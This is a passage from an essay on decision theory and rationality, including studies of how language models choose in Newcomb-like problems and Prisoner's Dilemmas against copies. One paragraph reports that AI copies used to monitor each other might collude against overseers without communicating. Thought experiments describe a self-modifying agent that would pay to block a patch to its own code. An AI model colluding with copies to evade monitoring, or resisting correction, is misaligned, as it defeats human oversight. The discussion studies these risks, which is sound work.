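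Later work confirms that plain cycles are rare. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for a small Qwen 3 model to 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. It is less clear whether the choices reflect a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models repeatedly compare 50 items in each of four subjects. In nearly every case, random noise around one ranking could not explain the inconsistencies. In a moral dilemma about a runaway car, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

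A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may resemble a parliament more than a single agent. But when a small model, OLMo 3 7B, was asked which of two cities has more people, it took nearly five rankings to account for its answers, so patchy knowledge can evidently produce the same pattern as competing values.

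*Incoherent Values?* tests the same idea by changing the outcomes. It uses 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable, and has models compare every rung with 30 other statements. Against any given statement, a model should choose a higher rung at least as often as a lower one. Averaged over 16 model set-ups, this held all the way up the ladder in only 59.5 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on reached 80.1 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 per cent and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 74.3 per cent, which counts against the idea that consistency simply comes with size. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models. The measure is strict, since one tiny dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure, and choices did generally follow the ladders. Still, when models compared two rungs directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent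 of the time, so they could tell which was better but did not apply that judgement consistently when comparing rungs with other statements.

Prices raise a similar difficulty. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models what a person would pay for various items and what payment would make swapping one item for another fair. No single utility function could reproduce the answers.

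The method is more deeply limited as a test of completeness, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a forced answer may be arbitrary. The design of a test can also determine its result for the other axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) instructs models to maximise money when it tests independence and continuity, so it measures how well they pursue a given goal.

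It is also unclear how far the fitted preferences guide behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after reading that the best entry would win funding for some outcome. Blind judges preferred work done for the model's highly ranked outcomes 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred work from models urged to try hard 76.8 per cent of the time.

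In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether models go wrong the same way each time. They took at least 30 samples per question on science, general-knowledge, coding and safety tests, mainly from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They split the error into *bias*, a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and *variance*, the scatter between attempts. The share of error that comes from variance, which they call "error-incoherence", rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were steadier than smaller ones on easy questions but more scattered on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Averaging many answers reduced the variance.

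Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes some way beyond their data. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model improves. If squared bias falls from 10 to 1 and variance from 10 to 4, total error drops by three quarters but error-incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The measure also requires a known right answer, which doesn't exist for most goals an agent might have. The models they tested date from 2025, and more recent ones handle far longer tasks.

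### Can an end be irrational?

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to GPT-4o, which implied that it would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. An agent could make that trade-off consistently without violating any axiom of rational choice.

Consistency alone rules out almost no behaviour. For any behaviour, we can write down a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that course of action and 0 to every other, and the behaviour maximises it. Even a robot that twitches forever maximises such a function. The coffee drinker also counts as consistent if we treat "one lump after three pointless swaps" as a separate outcome and suppose that she wanted it. Similarly, the choices of Allais's subjects fit expected utility theory if we treat "nothing, when I could have had a million" as worse than plain nothing.

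Gustafsson recognises the danger and allows us to treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. This restriction is sensible, but we can't apply it without deciding what it is rational to care about.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has the standard example of a consistent preference that seems irrational. A man cares about pleasure and pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, though he has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays and knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day and that he will mind it then. His preferences today can satisfy all four axioms. He seems to be making a mistake on Monday even if nobody exploits the later change in his preferences. A seller could exploit it by charging him on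 Monday to move a pain to Tuesday and on Tuesday to move it back, but anyone whose tastes change is open to that.

David Hume would have disagreed, since he held in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. On the Humean view, we can criticise a preference for resting on a false belief or for conflicting with the agent's other aims, but an ultimate end can't be irrational in itself. The view explains why argument so often fails to change what people fundamentally want, and it doesn't require mysterious facts about what is worth wanting. Sharon Street has defended it against Parfit's example, arguing that if we imagine a fully coherent person of this kind in detail, we find someone very unlike us who has still made no error. Parfit's answer is that anyone has a reason to avoid agony, whatever day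 of the week it falls on.

An absolute definition that takes preferences as an input follows Hume, and it would count the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays as rational if his preferences are consistent. Even a Humean needs more than consistency, though. *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, Xie et al., 2024) includes grounding in fact among its conditions for a rational agent, and consistency doesn't determine what probabilities an agent should start from. If Parfit is right, the definition also needs an account of which ends are worth having, and philosophers have not agreed on one. A Humean can do without most of that account but perhaps not all of it, because judging consistency still requires someone to decide whether a cup of coffee counts as a different outcome after three pointless swaps.

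## How should an agent work out what each option would lead to?

Even an agent with flawless preferences has to estimate what each option would lead to. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a student who gets this wrong when deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing has a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she has fun instead, and failing has a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she has fun. Whether she passes or fails, she will be better off if she hasn't studied, so she decides not to. Her mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on her chances. If she has a 90 per cent chance of passing when she studies and a 20 per cent chance when she doesn't, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, which is higher than the 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying.

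The probabilities therefore have to vary with the option, but decision theorists disagree about how. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, uses ordinary conditional probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Here P(S | A) is the probability of state S given that the agent chooses A. An agent that follows EDT chooses the option it would be most pleased to learn it was going to choose.

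*Causal decision theory* (CDT) counts only what an option can be expected to bring about. It has several versions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares. The philosopher David Lewis's version, from 1981, starts with *causal hypotheses*. Each one specifies in full how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what it does now. The formula is:

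EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

The probability of each hypothesis K is the same whichever option the agent is evaluating. The student might think it 20 per cent likely that she would pass whether or not she studied, 70 per cent likely that she would pass only if she studied, and 10 per cent likely that she would fail either way. With these probabilities, studying has a value of 0.1 and not studying has a value of −0.6, as before. The theories agree because studying is evidence that she will pass only to the extent that it helps her pass.

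They can disagree when an action is a sign of something it doesn't cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a precise way to separate causing something from being a sign of it. We draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. To find out what would happen if we set a variable to some value, we *intervene* on it. We delete every arrow leading into it, give it the chosen value, and recalculate the variables it affects, directly or indirectly. In a graph of a barometer, arrows run from air pressure to the needle and from air pressure to rain. If we see the needle fall, we should expect rain, but if we push it down by hand, we delete the arrow from air pressure to the needle, and rain is no more likely than it was.

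*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses both theories in this notation. EDT maximises E[U | D = d], the expected utility given that the agent's decision D is d. CDT maximises E[U | do(D = d)], the expected utility when an intervention sets D to d.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of disagreement is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You see an opaque box and a transparent box that contains $1,000. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed what you will do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Suppose its predictions are 99 per cent accurate and utility is proportional to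 money.

| | It predicted one box | It predicted two boxes | Expected value under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Under CDT, your choice can't affect whether the million is already in the box. If q is your probability that it is there, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

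A causal graph shows why the answers differ. Your predisposition causes both your choice and the prediction. If you learn that you are going to one-box, you learn something about your predisposition, and so about the prediction. Intervening on your choice deletes the arrow from predisposition to choice, so the choice no longer carries any information about what is in the box.

EDT recommends one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor's accuracy is p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000. These are equal when p is 0.5005, so EDT favours one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent. The threshold is this low because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

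One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. Their argument also raises the question of whether we should judge the choice or the kind of person who makes it. Two-boxers have an argument that goes back to Nozick. In Schwarz's version, a friend who knows what is in the opaque box wants to signal which choice will get you more money. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty. You already know what she would advise, so you may as well do it. Unlike Jill, who had to guard against a risk because she couldn't tell which drug was best, you know which choice is better on the facts.

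EDT can also recommend paying a lot to avoid learning something relevant to the choice, which is odd for a theory of rational choice. Suppose the predictor will show you the contents of the opaque box unless you pay it $100,000. Once you have seen inside, your choice gives you no new evidence about the contents, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. If you follow EDT and foresee this, you will expect a reliable predictor to have foreseen it too and left the box empty. Refusing to pay is then worth about $11,000, while paying and taking one box is worth $890,000.

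A one-boxer can admit that this is odd and still expect to leave with more money. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) observes that many theorists have strong opinions about which theory is best here without specifying an objective measure of performance. One-boxing wins if we compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, but two-boxing wins if we compare what the same person would get from the same pair of boxes by taking one box or both. Each theory does best by the measure its supporters would choose, so Newcomb's problem alone can't decide between them.

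### Playing against a copy

Critics of CDT have an example that is harder to dismiss as contrived than the puzzles about boxes. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic agents who play it once and know they are identical.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
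| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The numbers are the agent's own utilities, and the copy's are symmetrical. Under CDT, the agent can't affect what its copy does, so it assigns some fixed probability p to the copy's cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2p and defection 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Both agents reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1. Under EDT, cooperation is worth 2 and defection 1, since the copy is certain to do the same. Both agents therefore cooperate and each gets 2.

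Causal theorists reply that a decision should aim to produce good results, not evidence of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this reply for "psychological twins", two people who think alike and know it. If one twin cooperates, that is a good sign that the other will too, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate. Each twin would do better by defecting, whatever the other does.

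That position is reasonable for people who merely think alike, because one of them could still choose differently from the other. It is less convincing for identical programs with identical inputs, because CDT's calculation gives weight to impossible outcomes in which one copy cooperates and the other defects. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that CDT neglects logical connections between choices that have no causal connection. To account for these connections, we would need to say what would follow if a fixed program produced a different output, which is itself a difficult problem.

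They do agree with CDT about one variation. If someone can change one agent's code after the copy is made but before either agent acts, they should make that agent defect, because the change will not affect the copy. This reasoning does not apply to writing a program that will play against itself.

The copy doesn't have to be perfect either. If the other player has a 90 per cent chance of making the same choice as the agent, EDT values cooperation at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defection at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, it recommends cooperating whenever the chance of a match is above 75 per cent.

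### Good news for $100 million

EDT has trouble with correlations that seem irrelevant to the choice. Tobacco companies once suggested that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and that smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Schwarz considers what a smoker should do if this were true. Suppose smoking adds 1 to the smoker's utility, cancer subtracts 10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 for those who smoke and 0.2 for those who don't. Under EDT, smoking has an expected utility of −7 and not smoking has −2, so EDT appears to recommend giving up. But giving up would not remove the gene, and would only deprive the smoker of a pleasure and of some evidence about their health.

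Defenders of EDT answer with the *tickle defence*. If the gene works by causing a desire to smoke, the smoker can notice this desire, or "tickle", before deciding. The desire is already evidence of the gene, so acting on it adds none. Given the desire, cancer is equally likely whether or not the person smokes, so EDT recommends smoking. This answer works well when agents know their own motives well enough.

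Soares and Fallenstein designed a case, *evidential blackmail*, to which it doesn't apply. An artificial agent trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has read its source code, can predict its behaviour perfectly, and has found out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if and only if one of two things is true: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains all of this but doesn't reveal which is true.

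An agent that follows EDT will pay because, given the message, paying means that there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing means that there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. An agent that follows CDT will refuse because paying can't change whether a scandal has already happened. The tickle defence fails because the message and the agent's response together logically imply whether there is a scandal, however well the agent knows its own motives.

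| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | gets the message, pays $100 million | gets no message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that would refuse | gets no message, loses nothing | gets the message, refuses, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

A supporter of EDT could correctly reply that, among agents who receive the message, those who pay lose less than those who refuse. The same kind of comparison favours one-boxing. But an agent receives the message 99.6 per cent of the time if it is willing to pay and 0.4 per cent of the time if it isn't. Even an agent following EDT would choose to refuse if it could decide beforehand how to respond. EDT is therefore unstable in this case, because an agent following it would want to bind itself not to follow it later.

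Anyone who thinks an agent should cooperate with its copy and refuse the blackmailer has to reject both theories. This is one reason for proposing *updateless* and *functional decision theory* (UDT and FDT), which evaluate policies or decision algorithms instead of single acts. Many causal theorists see no need for them because they accept defecting against a copy.

### Copies and predictors in practice

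People rarely meet exact copies of themselves or reliable predictors of their behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues point out that AI systems may often meet both, because others can copy or inspect their source code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, adds that how rare a problem is matters only for some purposes. An engineer may ignore a problem a particular machine will never face, but someone defining ideal rationality has to account for it.

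The agent that books a holiday might negotiate with a hotel's agent built on the same language model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is already common, partly because users tend to choose from the few most capable models. Developers can also run an agent in a simulation before they release it, and act on what it does there. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate.

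Unlike the identical agents in the thought experiment, two copies of a language model with the same instructions may act differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose each copy cooperates with probability q and the random draws are independent. With the payoffs above, each copy can expect 2q² + 3q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + q. Both do better as q rises, so a developer who sets q for both copies should set it to 1. Yet on any single occasion, a copy that happened to defect would score one point more than if it had cooperated. The theories therefore still disagree when the copies choose partly at random.

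Cooperation between copies isn't always desirable. MacDermott and colleagues mention proposals to keep AI systems honest by having several of them monitor one another. These proposals rely on the systems not cooperating against their overseers. If the systems reason that their choices will match, they may collude without communicating.

### How philosophers and language models choose

Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without reaching agreement. A 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, asked them whether they would take one box or two. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports 31 per cent support for one-boxing. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, which breaks the answers down by speciality, reports 39 per cent support for two-boxing among 1,071 philosophers. Many of the rest were undecided or gave some other answer. Among the 48 decision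 theorists, 21 per cent favoured one box and 73 per cent two. The specialists' opinion deserves some weight because they know the arguments best, but people who find causal reasoning persuasive may also be more likely to specialise in decision theory.

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. Some questions test skill, such as working out what CDT recommends, and others ask what the agent should do. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Oesterheld's group found that language models that scored better on the skill questions favoured EDT's answers more often. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own recent models, and that models agreed with EDT more when given more computation for reasoning.

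The models' preference for EDT's answers isn't due to a lack of skill. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the 407 skill questions correctly. Random guessing would score 40 per cent, according to the research group Epoch AI.

It is less clear that the models really favour EDT, because FDT gives the same answer to most of the questions. Anthropic examined 102 responses in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it followed FDT in ten. On one of the questions, evidential blackmail, Mythos 5 refused to pay. But in its reasoning it named the paper the problem came from and the expected answer, so the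 response may show knowledge of the literature more than a settled way of choosing.

*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, found a similar mixture. Seven leading models all chose one box, and the six that answered the question about the smoking gene all chose to smoke. When the test replaced the million with $1,001, two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, switched to two boxes. The post treats switching as a sign that a model wasn't reasoning from principle, but EDT recommends the switch because, with a 99 per cent accurate predictor, one box is then worth about $991 and two boxes about $1,010. Grok 4 did this calculation but still took one box.

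Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour more directly by having nine models play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten trials for each condition. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then gave the models a score for how similar the other player was. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

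The six models' behaviour looks like evidential reasoning, but some models responded to worthless evidence. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more as the score rose, even when the researchers told them that it came from comparing random coin tosses. A careful follower of EDT would have ignored the score, because matching coin tosses are no evidence of how another player will choose.

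Training can also change which theory a model favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes a 2026 experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model played dilemmas against copies of itself, where cooperating lowered its own score by one point and raised the other copy's by two. The experimenters generated 16 attempts at a time, scored each by its average result against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. In a mixed group, defectors always scored higher than cooperators, so training favoured defection even though every copy would have scored more if all had cooperated.

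After this training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's 130 questions about what an agent should do, the model switched from EDT's answer to CDT's on 24 questions and did the reverse on two. The experimenters chose a simplified set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it is in the training of commercial models.

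## Should we judge acts, policies or whole agents?

A developer who sets the behaviour of two copies of an agent at once should make both cooperate, although either copy would gain a point by defecting. The developer chooses a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every history of observations the agent might have, while each copy chooses a single act. Usually the best policy consists of the best acts, so it doesn't matter which we judge. But if other people can predict what an agent will do, its best policy may include acts that look like obvious mistakes when the agent has to carry them out.

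### Why a theory might advise against following it

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has argued that people in many disputes about decision theory confuse a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. Under CDT as a criterion, a decision is rational only if it can be expected to cause the best results. CDT as a procedure is an algorithm that an agent runs whenever it has to choose. Someone can accept the criterion and still refuse to build a machine that runs the algorithm, because building a machine is also an act, and by the criterion they should build whichever machine will cause the best results. If the machine is going to face Newcomb's predictor, it should be a one-boxer, because building it that way before the prediction causes the predictor to put the million in the box.

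A theory is *self-effacing* if it recommends adopting some other way of deciding. Many people think utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, is self-effacing. Calculating the welfare at stake in every act takes time, and people tend to distrust those who do it. Philosophers don't usually conclude from this that utilitarianism is false.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes an armed robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer affect him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. A causal theorist can likewise hold that it is sensible to build a one-boxing machine, even though it will sometimes choose irrationally.

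Garfinkel's critics at MIRI reply that they want a criterion too. Functional decision theory specifies which output an agent should produce, but not the steps for producing it. The critics see the poor results of CDT and EDT as evidence that theorists have misunderstood what makes a decision good. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) add in *Functional Decision Theory* that the correct theory should imply that agents should use it. Otherwise, learning the correct theory could leave people worse off, and we might have reason to keep it from people we love.

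That would be strange, but Parfit's example shows that it isn't absurd. It can be rational to give yourself a disposition even if some of the acts that follow from it are irrational, so anyone who argues from the best disposition to the right act needs a further premise. The disagreement matters less to an engineer than one might expect, since both sides would build a one-boxer. It matters more when somebody can base a prediction on an earlier version of the machine.

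### Paying for a coin that landed tails

The problem known as *counterfactual mugging* clearly shows the difference between judging acts and judging policies. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. You know all of this, and the coin has landed tails.

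| | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Policy of refusing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, anyone who cares about money should want to be a person who pays. Paying is the better policy whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.5 per cent.

After the coin lands tails, paying costs you $100 and brings you nothing. An agent that follows CDT refuses because paying can't cause the coin to have landed heads. An agent that follows EDT also refuses because it has already seen tails, so paying would give it no evidence that it will gain anything.

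The only reason to pay the $100 is that you would have agreed to if someone had asked you before the toss. Someone who pays can compare it to an insurance premium, which is worth paying even if the house never burns down. But we pay premiums before we know whether there will be a fire, whereas here you already know you lost the toss, and you never agreed to pay.

### Blackmail, and a change of code that comes too late

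Soares and Fallenstein describe a less generous predictor in *counterfactual blackmail*. As in evidential blackmail, a share-trading agent faces a researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code. This time the researcher has written a virus that can crash the market. Once the researcher releases the virus, they can't stop it, and it will cause a crash within a day unless the agent pays $100 million. A crash would cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each, so the researcher doesn't want one either and releases the virus only if the agent is very likely to pay.

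Once the virus is out, an agent that follows CDT pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this and so releases the virus. An agent that would refuse to pay never faces the threat and loses nothing.

Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the researcher always threatens agents that would pay, and threatens agents that would refuse with probability e. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs an average of e × $150 million, so refusing is better if e is below two thirds. In a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage. Refusing is better only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a thousand agents that would refuse.

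An agent that follows CDT and can rewrite its own code can avoid blackmail by making itself refuse all blackmail before the researcher obtains its code, because the change will cause the researcher to leave it alone. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, an agent that rewrites itself to cooperate before anyone copies it will score 2 instead of 1, since the copy will contain the change. But if both agents already exist and follow CDT, each treats the other's code as fixed and has no reason to change its own. CDT therefore recommends the change before the copying and recommends against it afterwards, even though the agent's preferences are the same.

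Soares and Fallenstein worked out what such an agent would turn itself into. When it changed itself, it would commit to the acts it expected, at that time, to cause the best results. Afterwards it would do well against predictors who had examined its new code, but still do as badly as before against any who had used its old code.

*Retro blackmail* exploits this weakness. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, and the researcher uses the agent's original code to predict whether it will. An agent that follows CDT reasons that nothing it does now can affect a prediction made from the old code. If the researcher expects it to pay, the threat will come anyway, and the agent will be better off if it can still pay. So it leaves its code alone, the researcher correctly predicts this, and the agent loses $100 million.

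Such an agent might even pay to stop someone else from fixing the problem. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that, if the agent is certain that the researcher expects it to pay, it would give up $49 million to avoid a patch that made it refuse to pay. It reasons that the patch would only increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million.

It wouldn't help the agent to rewrite itself earlier, because the researcher can always use the version from before the change. Anyone who keeps an early version of a real AI system could be in a similar position. The case is also a problem for the idea that a capable machine could be left to improve its own decision theory. A machine that starts with CDT will foresee many of the theory's failures and guard against them, but it has no reason to correct this one.

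### Choosing a policy, and choosing an output

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes two changes to CDT. The first is to choose a whole policy and then do whatever it prescribes. In symbols, the agent finds the policy π that maximises

Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

where P(w) is the prior probability of world w and U(w, π) is the utility of following π in that world. It then looks up the action that π assigns to what it has observed. The theory is "updateless" because the agent uses its observations only to look up an action, and never to revise the probabilities by which it ranked the policies. In the counterfactual mugging, it still gives heads a probability of one half after seeing tails, so it pays.

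The first change isn't enough if the agent still evaluates policies by what they would cause. This goes wrong in Schwarz's case *Middle Knowledge*. The left-hand door leads to a room with $7 in a transparent box. The right-hand door leads to a room with a black box and a white box, from which you may take one. A psychologist has worked out which one you would take and put $10 in it. If you have no idea which box that is, the plans "right, then black" and "right, then white" each have an expected value of $5, since the money is equally likely to be in either box. The best plan is therefore to go left, even though you will find $10 if you go right and pick a box.

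The second change deals with this. An agent that follows UDT supposes that its decision *algorithm* produces a different output, and that every copy and accurate prediction of the algorithm changes to match. It would see that "right, then black" leads to $10, because the psychologist would have predicted black. In retro blackmail, it would see that if its algorithm decides to refuse, the researcher will find the same decision in the original code.

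| What the agent evaluates | Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Counterfactual blackmail | Retro blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, by what they cause (CDT) | refuses | pays | pays |
| Policies, by what they cause | pays | refuses | pays |
| Policies, as outputs of its algorithm (UDT) | pays | refuses | refuses |

The second row assumes that the agent chooses its policy before the predictor examines it.

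Functional decision theory (FDT) develops the same idea. Yudkowsky and Soares define it by analogy with CDT, but the agent intervenes on the output of the mathematical function F that it uses to decide, rather than on its physical action. After observing x, it chooses the output a that maximises E[U | do(F(x) = a)]. The paper applies this to single outputs for simplicity, but they prefer a version that selects policies, which makes FDT very similar to UDT.

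They illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if we suppose that the correct answer on one is different, we have to suppose the same about the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, supposing that one is painted green gives us no reason to suppose that the other is too. A reliable predictor is connected to the agent as the two answers are to each other, whereas the gene in the smoking case is more like the colour. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing, cooperating with a copy, and smoking.

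Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what would happen if a function had a different output. An updateless theory also depends heavily on its prior. If a designer builds an agent after the coin has landed tails and includes the result in its initial beliefs, the agent gives heads a probability of zero and has no reason to pay. Two agents that both follow UDT could see the same coin and act differently because one learned the result and the other started out knowing it. An absolute definition of a rational agent would have to specify how much the agent should know at the start.

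### "If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?"

The main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it end up better off. Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss, makes this argument attractive because it doesn't involve boxes or strange machines. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether the traveller is lying. Death would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

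Once in the city, a traveller who follows CDT or EDT keeps the $1,000. Knowing this in advance, the traveller can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave without them. This traveller's expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A traveller who will pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. FDT recommends paying, even after the traveller has reached the city and the driver can't take back the lift.

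Many people agree that the traveller should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the case has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where most people would take both. In that version, the predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 in the other when you see both full. They conclude that we shouldn't trust intuitions much when they depend on how the story is told. But as they concede, the cases may differ in more than the telling, because a traveller who doesn't pay cheats someone who saved their life.

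Causal theorists reply that some problems reward irrationality. A predictor could give a million dollars to anyone who always chooses the option that comes first in the alphabet. Such people would get rich, but that wouldn't make "alphabetical decision theory" correct. On this view, Newcomb's predictor similarly rewards one-boxers for being irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabet predictor rewards people for *how* they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards them only for *what* they will do, and anyone can take one box. Informally, they call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They claim FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem they have been able to think of.

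This notion of a fair problem is hard to make precise. In a footnote, they imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Punishment depends only on what people do, so the problem seems to meet the definition, but the FDT agent always loses and agents with other theories may win. They regard this as unfair to FDT, and suggest comparing its result with that of a CDT agent who is punished for acting like a copy of itself. They don't know how to make such adjustments in general. Until someone does, the claim that FDT wins every fair problem is difficult to test, because one can always suspect that a problem it loses is unfair.

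Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One of his cases raises this suspicion. Suppose you are deciding whether to have a child. You know that having one would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than never have existed. You also believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends that you have a child and be miserable. Someone in your position who followed CDT would stay childless and be happier.

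A defender of FDT can say that the problem is unfair because it specifies that the father followed FDT. If the father instead followed whatever theory the child follows, a family of causal theorists would tend to die out after one generation, while the FDT agents would at least exist. This is a reasonable argument about which theory one's whole family should follow, but it gives little help to a person who is already alive and has to decide.

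Schwarz also suggests a simpler remedy for cases like blackmail and the copy dilemma. If we want a machine that does well in a world like ours, we could build one that follows CDT and either cares about other people or hates giving in to threats. Its preferences would then lead it to cooperate or refuse. This is sensible engineering advice, and it avoids the problem of supposing that a function has a different output. But it changes the agent's utilities, so it leaves open what a *selfish* agent should do against its copy, and a definition that takes preferences as an input has to cover selfish agents too.

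### A bomb in the left-hand box

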